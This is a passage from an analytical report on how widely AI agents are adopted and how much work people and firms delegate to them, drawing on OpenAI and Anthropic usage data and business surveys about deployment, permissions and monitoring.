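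OpenAI's experience is evidence that people other than programmers want agents. Its lawyers and recruiters made Codex their main tool within a few months once it was free, familiar and connected to their work. This is weaker evidence of how many people elsewhere would pay for an agent. The gap may also widen because OpenAI's researchers, who are among the heaviest users, keep increasing their use. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, their part of the company used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for each human workday.

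### How many people use the agents now

User counts have grown several times over since the paper came out.

| Date in 2026 | Users of OpenAI's agents | Products counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | 1.6 million | Codex | Kahn |
| June 2 | More than 5 million a week | Codex | OpenAI |
| July 21 | 10 million a week | Codex and ChatGPT Work | The Next Web |
| September 29 | More than 35 million a week | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Sina |

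The March figure comes from Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026), and the June figure from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). The July figure is from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026). OpenAI reached it less than two weeks after launching ChatGPT Work, an agent for tasks across apps and files. The latest figure is from Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a report on OpenAI's developer conference.

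The definition of the series changes in July, when OpenAI also made its agents easier to reach. *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* (董) reports that OpenAI moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app on the day it launched ChatGPT Work. The combined count rose from 6 million on July 12 to 7 million about a day later. Such a sudden jump probably had more to do with a new model and easier access in a familiar app than with any change in what people wanted. It suggests that some of the earlier gap between chat and agents existed because agents were less convenient to use.

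About 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users used an agent in late September, assuming all agent users are also counted as ChatGPT users. In July the share was about 1%, based on the figure of over 900 million ChatGPT users in NDTV's *OpenAI's Agents Reach 10 Million Users After ChatGPT Work Debut*. The finding that fewer than 1% of individuals used Codex is therefore probably out of date, although the newer counts mix personal and business accounts.

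Even if only 3% of users use the agent, they could account for a large share of the tokens generated across both products. In June, organisations and individuals produced between 10 and 28 times as many tokens with the agent as the average user did in chat. At those rates, agents would generate between 22% and 45% of the combined output. Newer users may well use the agent less, which would put the share nearer the lower end of that range.

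In December, OpenAI widened access again by adding "dots", its always-on personal agents, to its $20-a-month Plus plan, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). More than 100 million people now pay for ChatGPT across consumer and business plans. That many people could soon have an always-on agent, but the figure doesn't indicate how many will use one.

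### Perplexity's search engine and its agents

Codex began as a tool for programmers, so its users may not reflect what people in general want from agents. Two studies of products from Perplexity, best known for its AI search engine, help correct this. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) covers early use of Comet, Perplexity's browser agent. According to Johnston and colleagues' summary, people used the agent both at work and in their private lives, for a broad range of tasks including shopping, travel, learning, media and job hunting. Most use still came from knowledge-intensive occupations, as Stein notes, and usage was higher in richer countries.

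Software's large share of Codex use reflects the product as well as the demand, because people bring errands to a browser agent that few would think of taking to a coding tool. But the breadth of early use doesn't show that any of these errands is popular. Someone who has just installed a browser agent may ask it to order groceries once, just to try it.

*How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (2026), by Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, compares Perplexity's Search product with Computer, its more autonomous agent, using matched tasks. People tend to take larger jobs to an agent, so token counts would make it appear to do more even if it worked exactly like a chatbot. Matching the tasks addresses this problem. On matched tasks, Computer still did substantially more of the work for the user and reduced the time to completion. It also widened the range of tasks that users attempted.

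The comparison gives people a practical reason to choose the agent even for a job they could do with search. But matching the tasks doesn't control for differences between users, and those who choose an autonomous product may be better at delegating or less bothered by mistakes. A shorter completion time is also less useful to someone who then has to check the result.

### Do agents replace chat or add to it?

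Johnston and colleagues conclude that Codex has largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside OpenAI. This is probably right for the company as a whole, because ChatGPT accounts for only 0.2% of tokens. If ChatGPT had once produced half of the total and its output had stayed level, total output would have had to grow 250-fold for its share to fall that low. The median researcher's output rose 56-fold between November 2025 and June 2026, more than the median in any other department. Heavy users may have pushed the total up faster than that, but probably not 250-fold.

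The legal department is a less clear case, because a falling ChatGPT share is poor evidence of replacement when total output grows quickly. The department's median member produced 13 times as many output tokens in June as in November, when nearly all of them came from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT output had stayed level, its share would still have fallen to about 8%. OpenAI reports only that the average lawyer or recruiter there generates more than 85% of their tokens on Codex, so lawyers could be using ChatGPT less than before, just as much, or even nearly twice as much.

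The same problem affects programming, which looks like the clearest case of people leaving chat for agents. Technical help fell by more than half as a share of ChatGPT messages in the year to July 2025, but total use grew so much that the number of technical messages more than doubled, from about 54 million to about 130 million a day. Some programmers certainly left, but new users more than made up for them.

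Outside OpenAI, most of the evidence suggests that agents add to chat use rather than replace it. According to Sina, ChatGPT gained about 200 million weekly users between July and September 2026, about eight times as many as the agents gained. People also use agents for work they wouldn't have brought to chat. At OpenAI, more than a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding, which many of them would previously have had to ask someone else to do. To settle the question, researchers would need to follow the same people before and after they first used an agent and count the questions they asked, since short exchanges add little to token totals.

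Any measure of demand for answers would also have to count the questions people ask the agent. Johnston and colleagues report that people commonly use Codex to ask how existing code works. OpenAI's staff, who have moved furthest away from ChatGPT at work, use Codex more than outside organisations do for web searches, research and finding things in internal documents. A recruiter who asks Codex about the company's relocation policy is using an agent to get an answer.

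## How much work users hand over to agents

Adoption figures don't show how much work people hand over to agents. Someone who asks an agent where a program stores its settings and someone who tells it to rebuild a payment system and comes back an hour later both count as users. Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has classified samples of conversations with Claude since early 2025 and has studied Claude Code in more detail. People leave more of the work to Claude Code than to Claude's chat product, but they still make most of the decisions about what it should do.

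### Automation and augmentation

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) divides Anthropic's two classes of use into five patterns, according to how the user and the model interact.

| Class | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive: the user gives a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth | "Translate this document" |
| Automation | Feedback loop: the user hands over a task and comments on the result | "Edit this email", then "make it more casual" |
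| Augmentation | Task iteration: the user and Claude work through the task together | Building up a speech paragraph by paragraph |
| Augmentation | Learning: the user asks for information or an explanation | Asking how a mortgage works |
| Augmentation | Validation: the user asks for comments on their own work | Asking whether an essay's argument holds up |

Because asking a question counts as augmentation, a rise in augmentation may mean that people are working more closely with Claude, or only that more of them are asking it simple factual questions. Feedback loops and task iteration are also hard to tell apart, since both involve several rounds of changes.

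The table below shows how the shares have changed. The 2025 figures come from Appel and colleagues and from the January 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report*. The chat figures for February 2026 come from Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a summary of the report that Anthropic published in March.

| Report | Data from | Automation in chat | Augmentation in chat | Automation on the API |
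|---|---|---|---|---|
| First report, 2025 | Around January 2025 | 41% | 56% | Not measured |
| September 2025 | August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | 44% | 53% | Lower |

The share of chat conversations that were directive, meaning that the user delegated the task to Claude, rose from 27% to 39% in the eight months to August 2025, and automation exceeded augmentation for the first time. By November, the directive share had fallen to 32%. Anthropic suggested that new features, such as file creation and a memory that lasts between conversations, had encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively. It still saw an underlying trend towards automation, because automation's share remained above its January 2025 level.

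The evidence for that trend is weak, because the figures depend on which model does the labelling. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August data with an older version of Claude, they got an automated share of 45% instead of 49%. That four-point difference is as large as the fall between August and November, when Anthropic changed the classifier again, and larger than the net rise of three points since January 2025. The chat series therefore shows no clear trend in either direction.

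Automation made up at least three-quarters of API use in 2025, in large part because programs use the API to send Claude tasks that need no back-and-forth, such as sorting a thousand invoices. The March 2026 *Anthropic Economic Index report* describes a slight rise in augmentation on the API and a sharp fall in automation, which can both be true only if many more records fitted neither class.

### Why a flat share can hide more delegation

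People who take their work to Claude Code drop out of the chat figures, as programmers did when they moved from ChatGPT to Codex. Suppose 100 people use the chat product and 50 of them hand over whole tasks. If ten of those 50 move to Claude Code, the share of chat users who hand over whole tasks falls from 50% to 44% (40 out of 90), even though nobody is delegating less.

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* for March describes coding as moving from collaborative use in chat to more automated use on the API. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18% in chat and rose by 14% on the API, where Claude Code accounts for much of the traffic. If the conversations that left chat were mostly collaborative, their departure would have raised the automated share of chat, so something else must have held it down.

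Some of what looks like growing collaboration may be passive question answering. Learning and validation accounted for the small rise in augmentation in February, and Anthropic also saw more simple factual queries about topics such as sport and the weather.

The automated share of chat also depends on the mix of new and experienced users. Among people who had joined at least six months earlier, 29.4% of chat conversations were directive, compared with 38.1% among newer users, according to Business Data Solutions. A year before, Anthropic had suggested that experienced users might automate more, not less. They may have learned that they get better results by working through a task with Claude, or they may be taking the tasks they want to delegate to Claude Code. The experienced group also excludes people who tried to delegate, got poor results and gave up. An influx of new users should have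 raised the automated share of chat, so the flat total probably combines changes in opposite directions.

The way agents work also affects how their work appears in the data. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, and Anthropic's sample treats each call as a separate record, even if it comes from the middle of a session. An engineer might ask for a bug fix and go to a meeting. One call then reads a file, another edits it and a third responds to a failed test. On its own, the third call may look like someone going back and forth with Claude, even though the feedback came from a program. This could explain why automation appeared to fall on the API as the coding agent spread, and why more records fitted neither class. PPC Land, a marketing news site, likewise attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

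### How much Claude decides

Anthropic also rates how far users leave decisions to Claude, on a scale from 1 (no autonomy) to 5 (extreme autonomy). This differs from automation because a fully automated task, such as translating a paragraph in one go, can leave Claude little to decide. In November 2025, automation was much more common on the API than in chat, yet chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Claude estimated that a person would need 1.7 hours for the typical API task, compared with 3.1 hours for a chat task. High automation on the API therefore often means that a small, routine job runs with nobody present.

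Average autonomy in chat hardly changed, rising from 3.38 in November to 3.41 in February. It differed more between products. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic sorted conversations by what they produced and compared Claude Code with chat and Cowork combined. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code for 26 of 31 types of output. The gap was 0.53 points for scripts and code snippets, and 0.37 points across all conversations.

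About two-thirds of the overall gap arose because people delegated more on the same tasks. The rest came from differences in what people made with each product. For example, apps, games and presentations leave many more choices open than calculations and translations do. The blog posts mentioned earlier, which took 13 rounds in chat or Cowork and one prompt in Claude Code, show the first effect clearly because people make similar requests in both places. The Claude Code user may still have contributed a good deal, since one prompt can contain a full outline and the session doesn't record later edits made by hand.

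A difference of 0.37 is less than a tenth of the scale's range. But the real difference between chat and agents is probably larger, because Anthropic grouped Cowork with chat even though it can also work alone for hours.

The choice of model explains only part of the gap. Claude Code used Opus, Anthropic's more capable class of model at the time, in 54% of sessions, compared with 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations using the cheaper Sonnet models, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. But someone who already intends to hand over a job is likely to choose Claude Code.

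### Who plans and who carries out the plan

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people and Claude divided decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, from some 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions included what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

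On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For example, a shop owner might decide that customers should be able to save a basket, while Claude chooses how to store it and writes the code. The averages count every listed decision equally, so they don't show who made the most important ones.

A typical session had about four rounds. Claude took around ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100, and wrote about 2,400 words per round. It took about eight actions per prompt when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions.

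People who knew more about the task got more work out of each prompt. Prompts from novices led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while those from experts led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Much of this gap reflects differences in what the two groups were doing. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the user's occupation, the model and the month, each of the four steps from novice to expert was associated with 9% more actions. Experts' prompts therefore led to about 40% more actions than novices' after adjustment, compared with more than twice as many before it. The measure is also somewhat circular, because Claude judged expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions, and precise directions make it easier to do a lot from one prompt.

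Experts' sessions also succeeded more often. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user achieved their goal and there was firm evidence of it, such as passing tests. Novices reached that standard in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28% to 33%. Knowing the subject seems to help people delegate, although Anthropic could not observe whether anyone used the results.

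The work became more varied. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions over the seven months, while running and configuring software rose from 14% to 21%. Data analysis and writing together roughly doubled, to about 20%. Across the period, people used 14% of sessions to plan a change or understand how an existing system worked, so some were using the agent largely to get answers.

The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person gives instructions. It leaves out runs that programs start on their own, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Users therefore probably make a smaller share of the decisions across all of Claude Code than the 70% and 20% found in these sessions.

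### Running time, approval and interruption

People rarely left Claude Code working alone for long in early 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed how long Claude worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user, and found a median of about 45 seconds. But the longest runs were growing, and the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

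This rise was steady and didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed to it. The figure then fell slightly after mid-January, as the number of Claude Code users doubled in about a month. Running time is an imperfect measure of delegation, because a faster model can do the same job in less time. The figure has also dated quickly. Anthropic has since described a project in which Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days on a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

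By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

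That interpretation is plausible, but the data don't show whether people were watching. Experienced users may take on harder jobs that need more correction, and nobody knows how closely they followed the turns they didn't interrupt. Some interruptions also had little to do with oversight. In about a third, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

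Claude also stopped to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to request approval before an action. Users' control therefore depends partly on the agent recognising when to ask. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

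People were less often involved in harder work. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls on the API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of calls appeared irreversible, but this share can make delegation look safer than it is. For example, an agent that makes 99 calls to prepare a customer email and one to send it has taken an irreversible action, even though only 1% of its calls were irreversible.

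### Delegation among Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's employees hand much more work to agents than its customers do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents directed by staff worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. They can't supervise all this work by reading, so they spend time building tools that show what the agents are doing.

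Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* gives more figures from the same study. Setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Agents spent around 80% of session time waiting for a person. If the six-to-one ratio includes that waiting, the agents worked for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour.

Research at Anthropic has changed faster still. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that Claude led less than 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Leading means that Claude carries a task from start to finish under human supervision. Claude either led or collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, so collaboration still accounted for at least 64%. Like the figures for OpenAI's staff, these are better evidence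 of what is possible than of what other firms will do soon.

### What Claude's users can and cannot show

Data from one company are most useful for comparing its products and tracking how people use them. Anthropic can compare similar tasks, and even the same class of model, in chat and in Claude Code, which would be much harder with figures from two companies. The Codex data also show people giving agents longer tasks, so the growth in delegation isn't limited to Claude.

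The levels are much less likely to apply elsewhere. About a third of Claude's chat conversations in late 2025 were about computing or mathematical work, and software engineering accounted for nearly half the tool calls on Anthropic's API. Programmers can check code by running it, but Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could slow the growth of trust there. The API data also leave out customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. None of these figures can show what share of the public wants to delegate, because they exclude people who chose another product or none.

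As with ChatGPT, the company's own model labels the conversations, and outsiders have had little chance to ask different questions. In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which groups at Stanford and Oxford, along with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, designed their own studies of Claude's usage data. Benzinga (2026) reports that in one study, more than half of roughly 250,000 conversations involved people delegating consequential tasks. That sample combined chat with Claude Code, so it doesn't contradict the lower automated share in chat. The researchers chose the questions, but they still studied Anthropic's users with Anthropic's analysis software.

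### Tools that change things

Stein's study of agent tools covers use across AI companies, because agents built on many different models can use the same tools. Action tools, which change something outside the model, rose from 27% to 65% of all downloads, and from 21% to 71% of downloads of tools from registered companies. Only 36% of published tools are action tools, so counting published tools would understate the demand for them.

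Much of the growth came from tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools, which include these and tools that run arbitrary code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. An agent can do far more with a general-purpose tool than with one that can only add an event to a calendar, and a user who installs one is less able to predict what the agent will do with it.

The exact shares depend on how Stein counted downloads. Developers package tools in programs called servers, and the study counts each installation of a server as one use of every tool in it. If a browser server contains 20 tools for clicking and typing, installing it once counts as 20 uses of action tools, even if the agent only clicks. A move towards larger packages could therefore raise the share of action tools without any change in what agents do. Software and IT servers also account for 90%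 of server downloads, and an action taken with one may be as modest as editing a file on the developer's own machine.

Relatively few tools support high-stakes work, and those that do mostly handle its less risky parts. Medical tools, for instance, can process images but not authorise prescriptions. Finance is the main exception. The number of servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about as fast as the total number of agent tools, which grew about 36-fold.

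## What firms deploy and what they let agents do

The figures from OpenAI and Anthropic cover only their own customers. Surveys of firms cover a wider group, and some include firms that don't use AI. But their results depend on what a manager knows about the firm's AI use and what that manager takes "agent" to mean. Most of these surveys still suggest that many firms have agents but fewer let them act on anything important.

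### What official statistics count

National statistics offices draw the most representative samples, but they rarely count agents separately. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions in the last two weeks. Until October 2026, the question listed "virtual agents" and voice recognition among its examples of AI (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The share of businesses answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% by early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

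Other countries' categories also fail to separate AI that answers questions from AI that acts. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) groups virtual agents with chatbots, and 28.2% of AI-using businesses reported one or the other. In the EU, the most common use in 2025 was analysing written language, at 11.8% of businesses, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. One Irish category comes closer to agents, but it combines automating workflows with assisting in decisions. Fox's *More than 20% of businesses in Ireland used AI in 2025* reports that 29% of large Irish enterprises fell into this category, which would include both a firm that lets software pay its invoices and a firm that asks for advice about them.

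The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, asked about agents in a telephone survey of 3,500 private businesses with at least five employees, conducted between February and May 2025. *AI Adoption Research* (2026) reports that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used agentic AI, or about 1% of all businesses. Among the AI users, 85% had tools that process or write text. Few of the managers who gave longer interviews knew the term "agentic AI", so some firms may have had agents without recognising them. The survey also predates most of the growth in agent use at OpenAI's customers. ONS, the UK's statistics office, put AI use at 35% of firms with ten or more employees in June 2026, but its breakdown by type of AI has no category for agents.

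Official surveys offer better evidence on how people use AI to answer questions. In a Census survey of US workers in March 2026, 37% had used AI at work to search for information or technical help, more than for any other task, according to Route Fifty's *AI is already on the job, and Census is keeping count* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that among firms whose workers used generative AI, 85% mentioned writing or editing, 50% searching for information and 47% analysing documents. Someone answering for a whole firm may see the documents that staff write with AI but not the questions they ask it. About 117,000 businesses responded, only about 10% of those surveyed.

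### Chatbots are more widespread than agents

For McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) asked 1,719 people about their organisations in May and June. 47% said their organisation was scaling chatbots across the enterprise, meaning it had moved beyond experiments and pilots. About two in ten said the same of agents, and a similar share said it of software coding agents. The survey defined agents as AI systems that act in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own, which should exclude ordinary chatbots.

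More organisations qualify if scaling agents in one business function is enough. Among those with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, the share was 40%, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations it was 22%, almost unchanged. Including experiments and pilots raises the figures to 73% and 59%. The shares for individual functions are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* highlights 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management and 3% for manufacturing. Figures from the same survey therefore range from 3% to 73%, depending on which organisations, functions and stages of use are counted.

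None of these figures shows how many people use the tools. A bank might scale a chatbot to 50,000 employees and a coding agent to 500 engineers, and the survey would count each once. The gap between chatbots and agents is probably wider than 47% to 20% when measured by number of users, but agents may well be ahead in the amount of machine work, as they are among OpenAI's organisational customers.

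Firms value what coding agents produce. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with these tools.

### Why estimates of agent use differ

In other surveys, the share of firms with agents ranges from 17% to 89%. The low figure is from a 2026 survey of chief information officers by the research and advisory company Gartner, as quoted by Digital Applied (2026). PYMNTS's *51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology*, a November 2026 study of large US companies, reports the high one.

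The wording of a survey question can greatly change the measured rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the US Census Bureau asked whether businesses used AI in "producing goods or services". When it changed this to "any of its business functions", the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). The rise came from the new wording, which let firms count AI use in marketing and administration.

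Survey results also depend on which firms are included, because large firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of firms in the Census data use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. Most surveys about agents exclude small firms.

Definitions of an agent vary most of all. In a survey by Genpact, which runs business processes for other firms, 79% of respondents had agents "in production", but EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking* (2026) reports that they could count chatbots and copilots as agents. Only 20% said their organisations used agents broadly and consistently across functions, which is close to McKinsey's figure for agents scaled across the enterprise. The table also includes a KPMG survey, quoted by Enterprise DNA.

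| Survey | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, early 2025 | UK businesses with at least five employees | Using or piloting agentic AI | About 1% |
| Gartner, in Digital Applied | Chief information officers | Having deployed agents | 17% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
| KPMG, in Enterprise DNA | 2,145 senior business leaders in 20 countries | Employees having adopted agents | 56% |
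| Genpact, in EconoTimes | 2,005 senior decision-makers at firms with revenue of at least $1 billion | Agents in production, possibly including chatbots | 79% |
| PYMNTS | Large US companies | Using agentic AI | 89% |

KPMG's figure was 23% only one quarter earlier. Firms rarely change that fast, so a change in the survey's question or sample may explain part of the rise. People who answer such surveys may also have little experience with the tools. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

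Most surveys about agents come from companies that sell AI services or advice. Reports of high adoption may encourage hesitant clients, and reports of poor results or weak controls create work for consultants. Genpact, for example, published its findings alongside its own approach to running agents. The figures may still be accurate, but the more neutral official surveys have so far produced the lowest estimates. This is partly because they include small firms and, in DSIT's case, because the fieldwork is old.

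### Having an agent and letting it act

A firm can deploy an agent without allowing it to do much. Although 89% of the companies in PYMNTS's study use agents, 78% would limit them to reading company directories. Only 20% would let agents complete tasks, with or without a person's approval.

A larger survey suggests that firms are more willing to delegate. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) surveyed 1,754 senior leaders in July and August about how their organisations used agents. Lower-risk internal tasks, such as searching for knowledge and summarising documents, were the most common use, at 83% of organisations, and 60% used agents in dealings with customers. Agents could make or approve material business decisions at 41% of organisations, including 21% that let them initiate financial transactions and 19% that let them sign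 and execute contracts.

The two results are closer than they look. EY surveyed only organisations that already used agents, most of them large, and a firm presumably counts towards the 41% if even one of its agents has this authority. PYMNTS seems to have asked about the limits a company would set on agents in general. A cautious company could let one well-tested agent approve small refunds and give all the others read-only access.

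Firms may also be more willing to delegate in principle than in practice. In EY's sample, only 6% of organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Of that group, 54% trusted agents to act on financial transactions without prior approval, compared with 33% of the rest. Across the whole sample, that is about 34%, well above the 21% that let agents initiate transactions. Some of the difference may come from the wording of the questions, but it would also arise if executives trusted agents before their finance departments had given the agents access.

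EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026) reports a similar obstacle in IBM's survey of 1,667 executives responsible for AI. In the survey, 48% said agents could start and complete tasks that spanned workflows, but 75% said governance, risk or compliance had delayed action by AI.

Small businesses delegate much less to AI. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey of these workers for the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation, in which 64% of AI users said they used it mainly for personal productivity, such as drafting, summarising and brainstorming, while 6% automated workflows with minimal human involvement. DSIT likewise found that 67% of AI-using businesses in the UK checked or contributed to AI outputs to a significant degree, and that only 2% did no checking.

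Lack of trust is part of the reason, though easy to exaggerate. KESQ's *3/4 of small businesses don't trust AI for basic tasks* (2026) bases its title on a survey by Bluevine, a financial company, in which 22% of owners were completely confident that AI could do low-level tasks without supervision. Many of the other 78% might still let AI sort customer enquiries if someone glanced at the results.

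### Agents that answer questions

Much of what firms call agentic AI answers questions using company documents. The most common use in EY's survey was low-risk work, a category that includes knowledge search and summaries, and most companies in PYMNTS's study would let agents do little more than read. McKinsey's respondents have scaled agents most often in IT, followed by knowledge management, which includes finding and organising what a company knows.

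Suppose an employee asks how much parental leave the company offers. The agent searches the staff handbook, opens two policy documents, identifies one as out of date and replies with a figure and a link. A firm can reasonably call it an agent because it has used tools over several steps. But this is passive question answering, because the employee wanted information and will fill in the leave request personally. If the agent also submits the request, the firm has given it permission to act. A firm using either kind of agent would answer yes if surveyed only on whether it used agents.

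An agent without write access can still reveal a confidential document to the wrong employee, but it can't make an unwanted payment. Adoption figures don't show how many firms grant write access.

Data on actual use give a different impression. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* classifies a sample of more than 10 million messages from its enterprise customers and finds that nearly 75% of agentic messages are for coding or for running systems or agents. Even in recruiting departments, 32% of messages are for running systems or agents. Automation also accounted for most use of Anthropic's API in 2025.

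Surveys count every firm equally, while usage data give more weight to heavy users, many of whom are programmers. More firms may therefore use agents to answer questions than for any other purpose, even though coding makes up most of the activity.

### Heavy and typical users among firms

In June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the combined output tokens that OpenAI's enterprise customers used in Codex and ChatGPT, in line with the earlier study of its organisational users. A small group of firms accounts for a disproportionate share of this activity. Each month, OpenAI ranks its enterprise customers by output tokens per active user and compares the top 10% with those between the 45th and 55th percentiles, which it calls typical. The top group produced 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as the typical group in January and 8.3 times as many in June.

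If use at typical firms didn't fall in those months, use per person at the heaviest firms at least tripled. But the firms in both groups can change from month to month, so a wider gap doesn't mean the same firms keep pulling ahead. A firm might enter the top group because of one large software project and drop out when it ends.

Agent use could explain why heavy firms produce 8.3 times as many tokens per person as typical firms. In June, organisational Codex users produced about ten times as many tokens with it as the average user did in chat. If nobody at a typical firm used Codex, and staff at all firms used chat equally, about 73% of a heavy firm's staff would need to use Codex to produce that gap. A smaller number of very heavy users would have the same effect. This may be more likely, because only 21% of active users at the heaviest firms, and 9% at typical firms, use plugins in a given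 week. Plugins connect agents to company data and tools.

OpenAI infers from the modest growth in token use at typical firms that many still rely on simple chat assistants. OpenAI has an interest in persuading firms to use more AI, but independent surveys also find that few use it heavily. A European Central Bank analysis, reported by Il Sole 24 Ore, found that 70% of euro-area firms used AI in late 2025 and only 7% used it intensively. Among UK firms that use AI, 10% use it extensively, according to the ONS.

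Agents are also spreading beyond engineering. Between February and the summer of 2026, the number of weekly Codex users at enterprise customers grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, both from a low base, compared with fivefold in engineering.

### Errors and monitoring

In EY's survey, 99% of organisations had at least one agent problem or near miss in the past year that required someone to intervene or put it right. This is weak evidence of serious failures, because the figure includes wrong actions that the firm blocked before they had any effect, and the survey didn't measure severity. A firm with hundreds of agents would also find it hard to go a year without a single incident.

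Among organisations that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% of those with the full set of monitoring, detection and recovery capabilities stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of those without the full set. The remaining 38% either let at least one through or couldn't say that they had caught them all. EY cautions that this is a correlation. Firms with good controls may also choose safer tasks or have more capable staff, and the data are self-reported.

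Many organisations lack basic means of oversight. Only 52% monitor most or all of their agents live, and 65% say they can immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. While 62% of respondents say that capable people oversee most or all of their agents, only 23% apply human judgement consistently to every agent. Since 41% let agents make or approve material decisions, some firms have probably delegated authority before they could reliably monitor how agents use it.

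### What holds firms back

Reliability is the most prominent obstacle at organisations that already have agents. In EY's survey, 55% named agents' reliability or judgement among their top three barriers to deployment. KESQ reported that 31% of small businesses said a lack of trust in AI's accuracy kept them from using it more deeply. The share citing data security and privacy rose from 23% to 33% in a year. In Canada, cybersecurity or privacy concerns limited the use of AI at 30% of businesses with at least 100 employees, compared with 13.4% of all businesses, according to Statistics Canada.

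Cost affects fewer firms, but it seems to limit the use of agents more than chatbots. Tinkoff and colleagues report that operating costs had constrained AI use at about one in five organisations. The figure was about one in ten for each of chatbots, agents and coding agents. Since more than twice as many organisations have scaled chatbots as agents, these similar figures suggest that cost is a more common problem among those that use agents. The organisations that gained most from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that cost had limited their use of coding agents, probably because they used these agents more.

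Permissions and liability are harder to separate. In IBM's survey, 73% of executives said their organisations had identified which decisions needed human oversight, but only 61% said they had set out decision rights clearly and applied them consistently, according to EconoTimes. A firm that hasn't settled who may authorise an agent's payment will also struggle to say who is responsible when it pays the wrong supplier. The firm can postpone both questions by limiting the agent to search and summaries.

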